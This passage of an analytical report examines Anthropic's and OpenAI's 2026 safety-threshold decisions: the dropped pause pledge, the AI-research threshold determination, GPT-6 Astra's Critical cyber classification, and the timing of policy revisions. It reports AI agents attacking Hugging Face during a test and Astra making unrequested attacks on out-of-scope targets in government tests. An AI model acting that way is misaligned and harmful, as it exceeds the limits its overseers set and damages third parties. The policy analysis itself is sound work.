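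The argument about competitors is strong if a pause would not change what they do. But a company that publicly stops might make it easier for others to stop, or for governments to require it. Anthropic relies on this kind of influence elsewhere in the policy, where it hopes to advance its industry-wide recommendations partly by setting an example.

Critics put more weight on the promise itself. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the old commitments when making important decisions. For example, an engineer might have joined Anthropic because of the pledge, or a legislator might have seen less need for a law. The argument from precommitment applies here too, because a pledge that Anthropic may withdraw once stopping looks expensive gives no protection in the one situation it was made for.

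Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed the change among his reasons to doubt Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei replied with examples of costly decisions, including delaying the release of a model called Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. These examples show that Anthropic sometimes accepts costs for reasons it considers important, but they don't replace a rule from which outsiders could know beforehand when it will do so. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* discusses the change alongside the rise in the company's value from about $4 billion when it made the pledge. Having more money at stake gives Anthropic a motive for the change but doesn't prove that money was the reason.

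The two sides' arguments imply different predictions. Anthropic's position would gain support if a careful developer paused and a rival then released an equally powerful model with weaker safeguards. It would lose support if rivals also paused, or if the developer that paused soon caught up. The critics' position would gain support if Anthropic crossed one of its own thresholds without adequate safeguards and kept training larger models because competitors were close. It would lose support if Anthropic accepted a long, expensive delay that no rule required.

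### Crossing the AI research threshold in November 2026

Anthropic's critics got a partial test in May 2026, when METR reviewed the company's first risk report. Anthropic had argued in it that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low, but METR did not think the report adequately supported this claim. In its next report, in August, Anthropic estimated the acceleration of research at less than a factor of two.

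METR then studied Anthropic for 11 weeks, with access to private data and staff. It estimated that the company's scores on a capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

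The policy's doubling is well inside that interval, so the data cannot show which side of the threshold Anthropic is on. Experts who knew the evidence also disagreed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the figures in the private version of the August report implied a factor of 1.97 by METR's calculation, though most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded from the same evidence that Anthropic had crossed it (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

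On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, in an amendment to the documents it had filed to sell shares to the public. According to Zinner, the company based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows the company to act on an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

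Acting on a forecast is sensible when the evidence arrives late, but it makes the decision hard to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify but argued that the details could help other developers move faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

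Under the 2025 policy, an acceleration of this size would have required security strong enough to stop theft by state-backed attackers, and Anthropic would have had to pause until it had that security. The present policy recommends roughly the same level of protection for the whole industry. Anthropic itself plans to research stronger security, log all critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour in the logs, and examine its models for hidden goals. It also planned to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it achieved this in October.

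The determination has one firm procedural consequence. If a future risk report covers a model above the threshold and omits information that outsiders would need to judge the risk, Anthropic must give an outside reviewer a nearly complete version of the report and ask the reviewer for a public assessment.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next large model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports that more than 100 additional employees would move to safety and security projects. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the decision.

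With rivals only months behind, none of the three situations in the policy's appendix appears to have required this delay. The delay therefore supports Anthropic's claim, written into the policy in April, that it would still stop voluntarily. But six weeks is short compared with the open-ended pause it once promised, and the company can decide for itself in January whether it has done enough. The delay is still evidence against the prediction that competition would prevent Anthropic from slowing down at all.

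### GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI reached a threshold in the same year without first rewriting it. In July 2026, a large group of its AI agents attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on a cybersecurity test. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model called Astra. It had come to this conclusion the night before, based on its own tests and experts' assessments (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

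Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls for that level. The company paused some work before it was certain that Astra was Critical. Reuters reported that this included internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cited both the attack and the evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards at every stage of training. OpenAI had also suspended for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August.

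On 1 September OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity, and two days later it began releasing the model. The main condition, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), was that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. Other customers would get a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI started with a limited set of organisations and planned to extend access within days to paying ChatGPT users and to developers who build on its models. It also planned to relax the restrictions for some users through a programme called Daybreak.

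The release began 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI's Critical level therefore worked as a condition for release, much like the EU's 10^25 threshold, rather than as a ban. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI had promised to release only models that scored Medium or lower once safeguards were taken into account. Even under that stricter-sounding rule, the company could have argued that the restricted version of Astra was no longer Critical.

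The release depends heavily on those safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs in a simulated network, the model completed an unrequested attack on a software supplier outside the permitted targets. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). These results are weak evidence of how often the public version would do the same, but they support OpenAI's decision to treat Astra differently from its predecessors.

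OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, ran the main tests, specified the controls and decided that they were good enough. No outside body had to agree to any of this. Axios reported in August that the company would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack. A rewrite would let OpenAI change the Critical level after learning what one of its own models can do.

### Revisions made close to a threshold

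Several of Anthropic's revisions came within two weeks of an event that made the old wording matter.

| Revision | Nearby event | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2025: ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders | 22 May 2025: Anthropic first applies ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 | 8 days before |
| 24 February 2026: unconditional pledge to pause ends | 10 February 2026: Anthropic calls its lower AI research threshold increasingly hard to rule out | 14 days after |
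| 26 May 2026: threshold for novel weapons rewritten | 9 June 2026: Anthropic finds that Claude Mythos 5 can significantly help well-resourced attackers but has not crossed the threshold | 14 days before |
| 8 July 2026: AI research threshold narrowed | 15 July 2026: Anthropic has models that METR thinks may have crossed it | 7 days before |

Some of the pattern may be coincidence, though it looks bad for the company. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. A day picked at random from that period would fall, on average, about 17 days after the most recent version, so a gap of 14 days is unremarkable. Coincidence is a weaker explanation for particular thresholds, because only one of the four later versions revised the weapons threshold.

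Honest revision would also produce short gaps. People often discover that a definition is unclear when they first apply it to a difficult case, and a company has little reason to spend months refining a threshold that its models are far from reaching. Anthropic had been saying since late 2025 that it was getting harder to rule out the lower AI research threshold with confidence. But a company that wanted to avoid its obligations would revise at the same point, so it is impossible to tell from the dates alone which explanation is right.

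Readers can judge a revision better if they know whether the old wording would have given a different answer. It might have for the insider exclusion, because Anthropic would have had to show that it could stop some of its own staff from stealing Opus 4. For the July 2026 change, METR's figure of 1.97 is so close to two that small choices about the baseline could matter more than the new wording. The public cannot make this comparison for the weapons threshold, because Anthropic has not published an assessment of Mythos 5 against the earlier text.

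The reasons for a revision are better evidence than its date. When NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA, it could point to studies suggesting that the work was less dangerous than scientists had feared. Anthropic made some of its early changes on a similar basis, such as its finding that self-copying at the level it first chose did not require ASL-3. But it ended its pledge to pause because its view of what its competitors would do had changed. It did not claim that its models had turned out to be safer, and it expected them to become more dangerous.

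The determination of 10 November is the best evidence against the view that Anthropic acted purely out of self-interest. Anthropic could have cited METR's uncertainty and waited. Instead, shortly before its shares were due to go on sale, it declared the threshold met on the basis of a forecast, without first changing the definition again. But a company that sells shares can be sued for not disclosing a serious risk, so Anthropic also had a legal reason to disclose what it expected.
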